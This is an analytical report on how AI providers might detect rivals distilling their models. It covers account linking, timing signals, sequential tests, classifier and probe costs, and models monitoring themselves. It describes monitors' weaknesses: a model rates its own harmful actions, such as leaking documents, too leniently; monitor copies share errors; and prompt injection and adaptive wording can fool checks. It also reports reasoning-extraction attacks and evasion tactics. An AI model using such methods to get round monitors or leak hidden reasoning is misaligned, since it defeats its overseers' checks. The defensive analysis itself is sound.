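Individual accounts may differ widely from the average. Moonshot's accounts, which are included in the first row, averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. If a tenth of the 24,000 accounts had carried nine-tenths of the traffic, those accounts would have averaged 6,000 exchanges and the rest only about 75. A monitor that judged each account separately could then have covered most of the exchanges while missing most of the accounts. The providers have not published the actual distribution, so outsiders can't tell how close this example is to it. An account in a proxy network may also carry other customers' requests,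 which make the distiller's requests a smaller share of its traffic.

When individual accounts send too few requests to test separately, the provider could work out which accounts belong together and pool their requests. Testing all traffic as one window would avoid that step, but the campaign would then be a tiny share of the whole, and Khilar found that nothing worked in that case. Statistical tests are fairly effective with 1,500 requests from one distiller, so the hard part is linking the accounts.

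### Signals that link accounts

Payment details are the simplest way to link accounts. Fifty accounts that use one card probably have one owner. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods. Network addresses can also link accounts, but less reliably, because everyone in an office or university may appear under one address. Both signals can have innocent explanations, such as a company that pays for its whole staff.

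A shared template can link accounts that have nothing else in common. According to Khilar, Anthropic connected Alibaba's accounts because they all used one fixed prompt. Reusing the prompt was careless, since a distiller can easily have a model reword it thousands of times. Templates can also link unrelated users, since thousands of programmers run the same open-source coding agent, which begins every job with the same instructions.

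The NSA, CISA and FBI list unusually high usage for an account's subscription as one of their warning signs. It makes the account suspicious but does not show which other accounts belong to the campaign. High usage does link accounts when many of them opened in the same week and all run at their limit from the first day. A sudden move to a new model also links accounts when hundreds of them make it within the same few minutes, although a new default setting could also explain the move, as it could for MiniMax's switch.

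Timing can link accounts even when their requests have no common subject. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, explains why. A distiller's software usually runs a fixed number of workers, each of which sends a request, waits for the answer and then sends the next request through another account. With eight workers and forty accounts, no more than eight accounts are ever busy, and soon after one falls idle another becomes active. Forty unrelated customers do not take turns like this. If $X_i$ is the number of requests in progress on account $i$ and $N$ is the total for the group, the ratio

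$$R = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(N)}{\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(X_i)}$$

is 1 for independent accounts. It is about 0.2 for eight workers who are each busy 80% of the time and pick among forty accounts at random, because the total hardly changes while the individual accounts switch on and off.

Khilar tested this on an experimental service with 742 accounts. The detector was given a fifth of a campaign's accounts and ranked all the others by how well their timing fitted the campaign. For campaigns that chose accounts at random or by similar rules, it ranked a campaign account above an unrelated one 92% to 98% of the time after 20 minutes of traffic. For campaigns that stayed with one account for a while, or went through their accounts in a fixed order, the figure was 64% to 81%. In three hours of logs from a real AI service, Khilar's methods also found two groups, of 46 and 56 accounts, whose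 members had sent almost identical numbers of requests, but the logs don't show whether these accounts were distilling.

The provider can also test a suspected link between two accounts by delaying the end of randomly chosen answers on one account by 150 milliseconds and checking whether the next request on the other arrives late too. If late arrivals are more common than chance would explain, the two accounts very likely share a worker. A distiller can hide the effect by adding random pauses of up to two seconds. A client that measures the gaps between pieces of text can also detect the delay, unless the provider spreads it over the whole answer.

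Some campaigns cannot be detected from timing. If each worker keeps to one account, the timing matches that of several honest customers running batch jobs. A relay that forwards requests from independent users through randomly chosen accounts also looks like independent users. Timing can also produce false positives. A legitimate company that spreads its work over ten of its own accounts looks like a campaign, because timing can show that accounts share infrastructure but not what it is used for.

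These signals are most useful in combination, because one can identify a few accounts from which to search for the rest. When an earlier version of Khilar's content detector raised an alarm, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but they made up only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. A provider can start from those accounts and search for others by timing, payment or address. In the WildChat experiments, a search by topic that started with 30% of a campaign's accounts recovered 96% to 100% of them. Khilar gave that search the campaign's size and set its thresholds with hindsight, so a provider would probably do worse.

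### What hides the links

Distillers can remove most of these signals by buying access through someone else. CNAS sorts the signals into four groups (the content of prompts, the customer's identity, the network, and behaviour over time) and describes who can see them on each route to a model.

| Route | What the model's developer sees | Who could identify the distiller |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | All four groups | The developer |
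| Cloud platform | Possibly nothing | The cloud company |
| Commercial aggregator | Prompts under the aggregator's name and address | The aggregator |
| Aggregator software run by the distiller | Prompts under whatever accounts the distiller has bought | Nobody else |
| Transfer station | Prompts mixed with other customers' | The reseller, in some cases |

Cloud platforms are a large gap in detection because they promise privacy. Amazon tells customers who use Claude through its cloud that it does not share their requests or the answers with the model's developer. Amazon could look for distillation, but CNAS doubts that cloud companies have as strong an incentive as model developers. They earn money from many developers' models, including those of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and their privacy promises may restrict what they can do with the data.

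Transfer stations, the resellers that serve Chinese customers, also send traffic through changing addresses, some of them in private homes. Blocking those addresses would also block legitimate customers. Resellers also plan for bans, and one of them, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its operating expenses. Resellers cannot hide the prompts, because the model has to process them, so content is the most reliable signal left. But distillation prompts arrive mixed with other customers' coding, translation and drafting requests, and this dilution weakens statistical tests.

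Limited data retention is a separate problem, because a test that compares this month's requests with last month's needs some record of both. A slow campaign may last longer than the provider keeps its logs, and some business customers have agreements that their requests won't be stored at all. Providers could keep only a numerical summary of each account's topics, which is all a detector like Khilar's needs, but some privacy agreements might forbid that too.

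Distillation is even harder to detect when the distiller buys other people's conversations. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, writes that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that buying third parties' conversations "remains an elusive vector". The requests in a reseller's logs have no common template, topic or timetable. The provider might well identify the reseller, but it could not tell from the traffic whether the reseller sells its logs.

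Khilar states the general limit as a theorem. Suppose an honest group sends requests in the same pattern as the campaign in a fraction $\pi$ of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of weeks. Then no test of the requests can catch the campaign more than $\alpha/\pi$ of the time. If such a group appears in one week out of five and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, it can catch the campaign at most 5% of the time. Honest equivalents of a reseller's ordinary customers are present every week, so for them $\pi$ is close to 1 and the test is nearly useless. Premise 2 therefore fails for this kind of distillation, however many requests the provider pools.

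### Sharing between providers

A distiller can also split a campaign among several providers. If it sends 4,500 requests in equal parts to three providers, each still receives a full window of 1,500, so a large campaign remains almost as easy to detect statistically. But each provider may lack context that another has. For example, one may know the payment details behind a group of accounts while another has noticed the suspicious prompts.

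Some sharing already takes place. In February Anthropic said that it was passing technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

According to CNAS, legal uncertainty slows the sharing of information between companies. Companies worry that exchanging information with competitors could violate antitrust rules. The Stored Communications Act also restricts the disclosure of customers' messages and records. It has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but it is unsettled whether that exception covers sharing across the industry. CNAS wants the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that companies may share account indicators, network origins and patterns of behaviour. In 2014, the two agencies gave similar antitrust assurances about sharing information on cyber threats.

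CNAS also proposes a shared database modelled on one that internet companies use against terrorist content. Each member would convert a suspicious prompt into a hash, a short code computed from the text, and upload only the code. If two members upload matching codes, they have probably seen the same campaign, and neither has revealed a customer's words. This would have worked well against Alibaba's single fixed prompt, but it would work badly against the variations Anthropic described in February, because changing one word completely changes an ordinary hash. Codes that stay similar for similar text would solve that problem, but they reveal more about the prompt and would produce more accidental matches between honest customers.

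CNAS would prefer the Frontier Model Forum to host the database, though xAI was not a member when CNAS wrote in June. CNAS would also include American aggregators such as OpenRouter, which know the customers behind the requests they forward. These aggregators depend on the developers for the models they sell, which gives them an incentive to join that resellers abroad don't have.

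## What detection in real time requires

Linking accounts and pooling their requests takes time, and premise 3 is that the provider can reach a verdict before the copied data is useful. How much time it has depends on what "real time" means. A provider has seconds if it wants to keep one response from leaving its servers, but may have months if it only wants to detect the distillation before a rival releases a model.

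### Four meanings of "real time"

In the strictest sense, real-time detection means the provider decides whether a request is illicit distillation before releasing a response. Google's claim about Gemini probably fits this definition, as do the classifiers Anthropic has built against attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that the current version of these classifiers has a false positive rate below 0.1%. This version blocks requests such as those to translate earlier reasoning into another language or write it inside particular tags.

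Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the company's new methods have together cut the data distillers harvest by 90% to 99%. This figure covers only reasoning tokens, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), so it leaves out answers, grades and new tasks. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises. Even a cut this large can leave distillers with a lot of data. If it had applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 million and 15 million would have got through. Distillers can also train models on the summaries they still receive. In Anthropic's own test, a student model trained on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according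 to 许.

Distillers can also look for gaps in a filter that judges each response separately. Anthropic describes a lab that sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the lab based a larger attack on the techniques that worked. A monitor that looked at the test requests together would have had thousands of failed attempts as evidence before the larger attack began.

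A provider can also judge a conversation after several turns. This helps when a request makes sense only in light of an earlier one, as with the translation trick. Distillers can get around this by splitting the attack across conversations. Johnson explains that in the July campaign against OpenAI, they copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation, then asked the model to decrypt it and write it out in another. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek did much the same to Claude. The first conversation in such an attack can be an ordinary question and answer.

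Most disclosed detections came while a campaign was running, which could be hours or months after it began. The fastest published figure is from 许, who writes that Anthropic banned some accounts less than two hours after they started an attack. A large campaign can still collect a lot of data in two hours. Alibaba's peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 250,000 every two hours, which is more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek's entire campaign in February. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

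In the loosest sense, real-time detection means that the provider discovers the distillation before the student model ships. Anthropic did this with MiniMax and apparently with Zhipu (the company behind Z.AI), since it says it identified a campaign before Zhipu released GLM 5.3. Any detection of Alibaba's distillation came too late to keep Claude's reasoning out of Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

| Meaning | Time available | Disclosed cases |
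|---|---|---|
| Before the response goes out | Seconds | Gemini, probably; Anthropic's current classifiers |
| Within a conversation | Minutes to hours | None clearly described |
| While the campaign is running | Hours to months | OpenAI in July; MiniMax; Alibaba's first pool of accounts |
| Before the student model ships | Weeks to months | MiniMax; apparently Zhipu before GLM 5.3 |
| Not stated | | DeepSeek and Moonshot in February; Xiaomi in spring 2026 |

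A warning just before the student model is released does not satisfy premise 3, because the distiller already has the data. The provider has to detect the distillation early in the campaign or withhold the valuable part of each response.

### Why most alarms are false

A provider that judges every request faces a problem familiar from computer security. Attacks are rare, so even a small false positive rate produces more false alarms than correct ones. Axelsson showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that, under reasonable assumptions, this makes the false alarm rate the limiting factor for systems that detect break-ins. If a fraction $\pi$ of requests are attacks,

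$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

Suppose a provider receives 100 million requests a day and 100,000 of them belong to a distillation campaign. A detector that catches 95% of the campaign's requests would raise 95,000 correct alarms. The table shows how many false alarms it would also raise.

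| False positive rate | False alarms a day | All alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999,000 | 1,094,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 99,900 | 194,900 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 9,990 | 104,990 | 90% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, catching all of the campaign's requests would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Precision is much higher for the largest campaigns. If the campaign sent 3 million of the 100 million requests, about Alibaba's peak, 75% of the requests flagged by the original detector would belong to the campaign, even at the same false positive rate.

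The illustration also makes the detector look more accurate than it would usually be, because most distillers' requests are too similar to honest ones to allow such low error rates. Anthropic reports a rate of under 0.1%, but only for attempts to extract reasoning, which are unusually easy to recognise.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every alarm wastes resources when so many are false, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. For distillation, waiting means collecting more requests from the same source before deciding whether to act.

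Judging requests in batches cuts the provider's false alarms from a million a day to about 200. The 100 million requests fill about 66,700 windows of 1,500, and Liu and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 0.3%. If the provider has grouped the traffic well enough that the campaign fills 67 windows of its own, the detector should flag all of them. Only a quarter of the 267 alarms are then correct, which is no better than a mediocre classifier of single requests, but a team of analysts could investigate them all.

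Both assumptions favor the detector. If the campaign's requests are scattered evenly over all the windows, each window contains one or two of them and the detector finds nothing. The 0.3% rate also comes from tests in which the honest traffic did not change over time. At the 11.6% rate Khilar measured on real conversations, the provider would get about 7,700 false alarms a day.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

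A fixed window makes the provider wait for 1,500 requests even if the first fifty are damning. The statistician Abraham Wald developed an alternative in the 1940s, called sequential testing, which updates the evidence after every observation and stops once there is enough. Let $P_a(x)$ be the probability that an attack request has the text $x$, and $P_b(x)$ the probability that a benign one does. After $n$ requests from one source, the evidence that it is a distiller is

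$$S_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{P_a(x_i)}{P_b(x_i)}$$

A request raises the total $S_n$ if it is more typical of distillers than of honest customers, and lowers it if the reverse is true. The provider raises an alarm when $S_n$ reaches $\ln(1/\alpha)$. If requests are independent, the probability that an honest source ever triggers an alarm is at most $\alpha$, because the ratio $P_a/P_b$ averages 1 over benign requests. The running product of these ratios therefore also averages 1, and such a product has a probability of at most $\alpha$ of ever reaching $1/\alpha$.

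For a distiller, the average increase per request is the relative entropy

$$D = \sum_x P_a(x)\ln\frac{P_a(x)}{P_b(x)}$$

measured in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The expected number of requests before an alarm is therefore roughly

$$E[n] \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

With $\alpha$ at one in a million and $D$ at 0.01 nats, this is 13.8/0.01, or about 1,400 requests.

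The invented traffic used earlier shows how small 0.01 nats is. In that example, 10% of benign requests and 15% of attack requests were unusual. Each unusual request adds $\ln(0.15/0.10) = 0.41$ to the total and each ordinary one subtracts 0.06, so a distiller's total rises by an average of 0.012 nats per request and triggers the alarm after about 1,130 requests.

A capable model has an advantage if it can tell apart the example's two kinds of unusual request, grading and the extraction of hidden reasoning. It then gains 0.029 nats of evidence per request and needs only about 480 requests to detect distillation. In the extreme case where a distiller sends only crude extraction attempts, and only one honest request in 10,000 looks like that, each attempt provides 9.2 nats and two are enough.

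In this kind of test, tightening the standard of proof by cutting $\alpha$ from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the wait, from about 700 requests to 1,400. But the guarantee against false alarms covers only honest sources whose traffic resembles the benign average. An honest essay-grading company would set off the alarm even faster than the distiller.

Accounts can also change hands or purposes. If a distiller buys an account with a year of honest use, evidence of distillation must first cancel out a large negative total before it can trigger an alarm. A common variant called CUSUM avoids this delay by never letting the total fall below zero. Honest accounts can then trigger false alarms repeatedly, but with the same threshold this happens on average at most once per million requests, or 100 times a day for 100 million daily requests.

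All of this assumes that the provider knows what distillers' requests look like, since it needs $P_a$. If a new campaign differs from the assumed pattern, evidence builds up more slowly or not at all. Liu and colleagues' detector avoids that assumption, but it has to wait for a full window, and they tested it offline. They mention that a real deployment could accumulate evidence across windows.

### Whether the alarm comes early enough

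An alarm after 1,400 requests would come early in most known campaigns. It would have interrupted the s1 researchers after about 2% of their collection, and DeepSeek's distillation of its own model after less than 0.2%. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the 2026 campaigns collected, but does not say how many fewer.

Some distillers need far fewer examples. The s1 student improved with a thousand randomly chosen examples, and one of Khilar's students improved with only 100. A test that takes 1,400 requests is useless against such distillers because they would have enough examples before it finished.

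The more serious difficulty is that the 1,400 requests are counted per source, and the provider may not know which accounts belong to the same source. If it judges each account separately, a distiller with $k$ accounts can send about $1,400k$ requests before most of the accounts trigger an alarm. The next table assumes 0.01 nats per request and equally busy accounts. The first row shows the illustrative campaign spread over a proxy network of 20,000 accounts. The other two use the volumes that Anthropic reports for Alibaba at its peak and for a ten-day operation by Zhipu.

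| Campaign | Requests a day | Accounts | Alarm if judged separately | Requests sent by then | Alarm if fully linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 100,000 | 20,000 | 280 days | 28 million | 20 minutes |
| Alibaba | 3 million | 3,500 | 1.6 days | 4.9 million | 40 seconds |
| Zhipu | 77,000 | 273 | 5 days | 380,000 | 26 minutes |

Alibaba and Zhipu were trying to extract reasoning, so their requests probably carried far more than 0.01 nats, and the real waits could have been much shorter. The gap between the separate and linked columns would remain because it depends only on the number of accounts. Linking accounts also takes time, and Khilar's timing method needed 20 minutes of traffic.

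A distiller can slow the test further by mixing in honest requests. In the example where 10% of honest requests and 15% of distillation requests are unusual, suppose only a tenth of a source's traffic is for distillation. The share of unusual requests falls to 10.5%, and the information per request drops to 0.00014 nats. The alarm now comes after about 100,000 requests. About 10,000 of those are for distillation, which is enough to copy a narrow skill. If the distiller uses a proxy network, the network's other customers supply the honest requests at no cost to the distiller.

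Premise 3 is therefore plausible for a large campaign whose accounts the provider can link quickly. It fails for a distiller who needs only a few hundred examples, or who has enough accounts the provider cannot link.

### Speed and cost

A provider could have a frontier model read every exchange a second time, but this would be expensive. Suppose the 100 million daily requests average 3,000 tokens with their responses, and reading a million tokens costs $5. The check would then cost $1.5 million a day. Requests from coding agents can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so the actual cost might be several times higher. Customers would also wait longer if the check had to finish before the response went out.

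Providers already have this problem with dangerous requests, and Anthropic has published detailed measurements of its solution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with two classifiers, smaller models that Anthropic trained on synthetic examples of permitted and forbidden content. One reads the request, and the other reads the response as the main model generates it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this system required 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of production traffic, and that these figures limited its practical use.

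Their own system uses much less compute because it works in stages. A check that needs very little compute covers all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first check because it doesn't refuse anything by itself.

In the final version, the cheap check is a linear probe. While the main model generates each token, it produces thousands of internal numbers, called activations, and the probe computes a weighted sum of them:

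$$p = \sigma(W^\top\psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The probe adds little computation because the main model has already produced the activations. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. They average the probe's score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it. When the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

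The researchers compared four designs, including their own version of the 2025 system. Paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it worked on more than five of them.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the 2025 design | Share of production traffic refused | High-risk jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts |
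|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and response | 100% | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.5 |

The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage during a month-long trial on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The cost figures compare the new design with the older classifiers, not with the model they protect. If the older design again added 23% to the cost of running the model, the new one would add about 0.8%. So checking every response before it goes out is affordable, but it works only if the text contains what the check is designed to detect.

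A filter can usually judge a request about weapons by its content, because instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them. Such a filter can also stop some distillation without recognising it. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because Fable's cyber safeguards got in the way. Zhipu's staff then moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards. But most distillers want ordinary algebra or software engineering, which no provider can block.

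The lightweight first stage would miss most ordinary distillation requests. If the total variation distance between distillation and benign requests is 0.05, a check that escalates 5.5% of benign requests can escalate at most 10.5% of distillation requests. At least 89.5% of distillation requests would never reach the stronger classifier, so improving that classifier would not help detect them.

A first stage that judges groups of requests avoids this limit. The 267 flagged windows in the illustration contain about 400,000 requests, or 0.4% of the day's traffic, and a frontier model could read all of them for about $6,000. But the provider has to wait for the windows to fill, so the distiller already has the responses by the time the frontier model starts reading.

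## Using the model as its own monitor

Premise 4 is that a model is suited to judge whether someone is copying it. That depends largely on what the provider lets the model read. The provider can set up the monitoring in four main ways.

| Arrangement | What the monitor can read | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model serving a customer judges its own conversation | One conversation | A short verdict | Rates its own work too favourably |
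| A second copy reads each exchange | One exchange | Up to the cost of serving the customer again | Misses much of what the first copy misses |
| A small classifier, or probe, reads the model's activations | The model's internal numbers for one exchange | Almost nothing | Unreliable on unfamiliar inputs |
| A copy works as an analyst | Logs and account data from many customers | Depends on how much it reads | Usually too late to hold back a response |

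### One exchange out of 16 million

One of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February might be a request to analyze some sales figures and set out the reasoning in full. The model answering it has no memory of the other exchanges, no account data and no information about where its answer will go.

Suppose also that distillers send 1% of all requests, and that each of their requests carries 0.01 nats of evidence, as in the earlier illustration. One such request multiplies the odds of distillation by $e^{0.01}$, or about 1.01, so the probability rises from 1% to 1.01%. The 16 million exchanges together contain about 160,000 nats, far more than the 13.8 the sequential test needed to raise an alarm, but each copy of the model sees only one exchange, and nothing combines the evidence from different exchanges.

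A more capable model would fix some of the possible failures here.

| Failure | Does greater capability fix it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooking a clue in the text, such as the output of a half-trained model | Mostly | |
| Falling for a reworded request for hidden reasoning | Mostly | Fixing the flaw that exposes the reasoning |
| Confusing a distiller with an honest customer who sends the same text | No | Account history |
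| Missing that hundreds of accounts sent variations of one prompt | No | Pooling requests |
| Missing that a reseller will sell the exchange next month | No | Probably nothing the provider has |

The last three failures happen because a single request doesn't contain enough information to judge it. A human expert who read only that request would fail in the same way.

### Judging its own conversation

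The model that serves the customer has already processed the conversation, so it can give a verdict by generating only a few more tokens. But *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that models are poor judges of work they have just done. In one experiment, models wrote patches for software bugs and then rated whether the patches were correct, and the researchers checked the patches with the official tests.

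When the model received the patch in a user message in a new conversation, its ratings had an AUROC of 0.99, which means that a working patch got a higher rating than a failing one 99% of the time. The AUROC fell to 0.89 when the model rated the patch in the same response in which it wrote it, and to 0.92 when it rated the patch one turn later. Most of the drop came from the model rating failing patches too highly.

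Other tests showed larger effects. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action. Letting a model reason for longer did not consistently help. Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it was the author also made little difference, so the bias seems to come from where the work appears in the conversation, not from a statement about who did it.

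None of these tests involved distillation, where the monitor judges a customer rather than its own code. The bias could still carry over, because a model that has just written a full solution has treated the request as acceptable, and flagging it as distillation would contradict that. Khullar and colleagues point out that developers can avoid most of the problem by moving the transcript into a new conversation. The model then has to read everything again, so the provider no longer saves compute.

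### A second copy and its blind spots

Monitoring all traffic with a comparably capable model could double the provider's costs, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). A separate copy's judgment isn't biased by having written the answer. But both copies have the same weights, so if a prompt tricks one into revealing its reasoning, the other may also classify that prompt as harmless.

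How much a second check adds depends on how often both monitors fail together. If one misses a fraction $p_1$ of cases, the other misses $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both miss is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If each check misses 10% of cases and their errors are independent, only 1% of cases get past both. If they always miss the same cases, $\rho$ is 1, 10% get past both, and the second check adds nothing. Two copies of the model with the same instructions would probably have a $\rho$ close to 1.

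Using a different company's model helps less than one might expect. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open models from five families on simple true-or-false claims, using probes to read each model's judgement from its activations. Errors correlated at 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. In the 10% example, that difference would lower the share both models miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. The measured benefit was about as small, with two models from the same family both accepting 9.8% of the false claims and two from different families both accepting 8.9%. With another type of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse, both accepting 8.9% compared with 8.4% for pairs from the same family.

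Checking with a second model may become less valuable as models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are substantially more correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. Suppose two models each miss 10% of cases, with a correlation of 0.3. Together they miss 3.7%, so the second catches 63% of what the first missed. If two better models each miss only 2%, but with a correlation of 0.6, together they miss fewer cases (1.2%), but the second catches only 39% of what the first missed.

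More effort doesn't necessarily help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models grading work against a rubric repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a specialised judging model, even at high effort. Some of these errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters, but the result is a reason not to treat agreement between two monitors as confirmation that they are right.

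A provider can't easily measure shared errors, because it doesn't know about the campaigns that every monitor missed. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial solution that needs no labels. The provider asks each monitor to judge a claim and its opposite separately, for example "one organisation controls these accounts" and "no one organisation controls these accounts". If both monitors accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. In the paper's experiments, up to 37% of the claims that two models accepted in their text answers were false, and the method could prove without labels that at least 11% were false. The method can't detect a shared error when both monitors accept the false claim and reject the true one, so passing the test doesn't show that monitors are reliable.

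### Reading the model's activations

Probes solve the cost problem. Kramár and colleagues built probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The best were about as accurate as a separate Gemini model that read the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the researchers sent the 8% of requests on which the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error rate than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since put such probes into its Gemini products.

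The probes were fragile when production inputs differed from their training data, especially in length. A basic probe averages its scores over all the tokens in a request. Suppose 20 suspicious tokens score 5 each and all the others score 0. The average is 1 in a request of 100 tokens, but only 0.005 in one of 20,000. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average, so a long harmless passage doesn't dilute the signal. This would matter for distillation too, because coding agents' requests are often very long.

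*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) explains that providers also have to build probes into the software that runs the model, because checking every token is otherwise too slow. It adds that legitimate and forbidden cybersecurity work are often so similar that it is hard to classify them accurately. With distillation, legitimate and illicit requests may have identical text. If a finance department and a distiller send the same text to the same model, the activations and the probe's score will be the same.

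This follows from a general rule about total variation distance. Activations are some function $g$ of the text, and no function can push two distributions further apart:

$$d\big(g(P_a),\, g(P_b)\big) \le d(P_a, P_b)$$

A probe can make the information in a request easier to use, but it can't add any. It can still help, because activations may indicate that a request is suspicious even when the model's answer doesn't mention it. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, two models both accepted 13.3% of false claims when the researchers read their text, and 9.1% when they used probes. The rate fell because the probes were more accurate, but the models' errors remained just as correlated.

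Training a probe for distillation would be harder than training one for cyberattacks. An expert can tell that a request asks for malware by reading it, but to label a request as distillation, the provider has to know who sent it and why. It knows that only for campaigns it has already found, so the probe could learn the habits of those distillers and miss others.

### Text written by the attacker

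The monitors described so far all depend on text the suspect wrote. A language model receives its instructions and the material it judges as one sequence of tokens, so an attacker can try to include text that the monitor treats as an instruction.

The NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax, one of the accused companies, used prompt injections to try to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. The agencies don't say whether this worked, and the target was a coding assistant, not a monitor. But a monitor built from the same model could be vulnerable to the same kind of manipulation.

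A model that monitors itself is especially vulnerable to planted instructions. In one of Khullar and colleagues' tests, models wrote insecure code because a comment in the files told them to, and the researchers then asked whether the code should be approved. Models were five times as likely to approve it when it appeared as their own earlier work as when they received it in a fresh conversation. This suggests that a model is less reliable as a monitor in the conversation where an attack has just succeeded than in a new one.

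A fresh copy of the model avoids that bias but still has to read the planted text. Probes don't follow instructions, but an attacker can experiment until the wording no longer triggers them, and Kramár and colleagues report that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. A provider is better protected if it bases its verdict partly on evidence that planted text can't change, such as which card paid for the account.

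### How much a stated probability is worth

A provider could ask the monitor for the probability of distillation instead of a yes or no, and act only when it is high. This works if the monitor is well calibrated, meaning that nine in ten of the cases it rates at 90% are distillation. A request doesn't show how common distillation is, so the monitor has to get that rate from another source.

Suppose the provider tests a monitor on a collection in which half the exchanges come from distillers, and finds it perfectly calibrated. A rating of 90% then means that the evidence favours distillation by nine to one. In live traffic where one exchange in a thousand comes from a distiller, the odds are

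$$9 \times \frac{1}{999} \approx 0.009$$

The true probability is therefore about 0.9%, a hundredth of the stated figure, even though the monitor assessed the text correctly. The provider can correct the figure itself if it knows the share of distillers in its traffic. But it can estimate that share only from the campaigns it has caught, and the share rises sharply when a new campaign starts.

Tests on fixed examples can also overstate how well a model monitors itself. Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC was 0.99 when it rated code from another source that was presented as its own, compared with the 0.89 or 0.92 given earlier for code it had written. Khullar and colleagues warn that a developer who chose an alarm threshold using the fixed examples would get more errors than expected in use.

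A monitor's confidence partly indicates whether it is right. Gorbett and colleagues tried to pick out the false claims among those that two models had both accepted. A score based only on the probes' confidence reached an AUROC of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance, and a detector trained on labelled errors reached 0.82. On unfamiliar datasets, performance fell to between 0.64 and 0.66. A new distillation campaign, when a provider most needs a reliable answer, would also be unfamiliar, so the provider should probably put less trust in the monitor's confidence.

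### Refusing to reveal hidden reasoning

Models are now much better at withholding their reasoning. OpenAI tested this in November 2026 by having other AI models attack GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. 日本時事新聞 reports the average success rates across six attacking models.

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
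| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The test was fairly demanding because the attackers adapted to what the target did, though they had only the information an outside user would have. OpenAI ran the test itself, and real distillers may try attacks that its six models did not.

The improvement would matter even against a large campaign. OpenAI counted 16,000 extraction prompts over two days in July. If the success rates for earlier requests applied to each prompt, about 8,600 would have worked against the older system and 32 against the newer one. This comparison is rough because an attack in the test may have involved several prompts.

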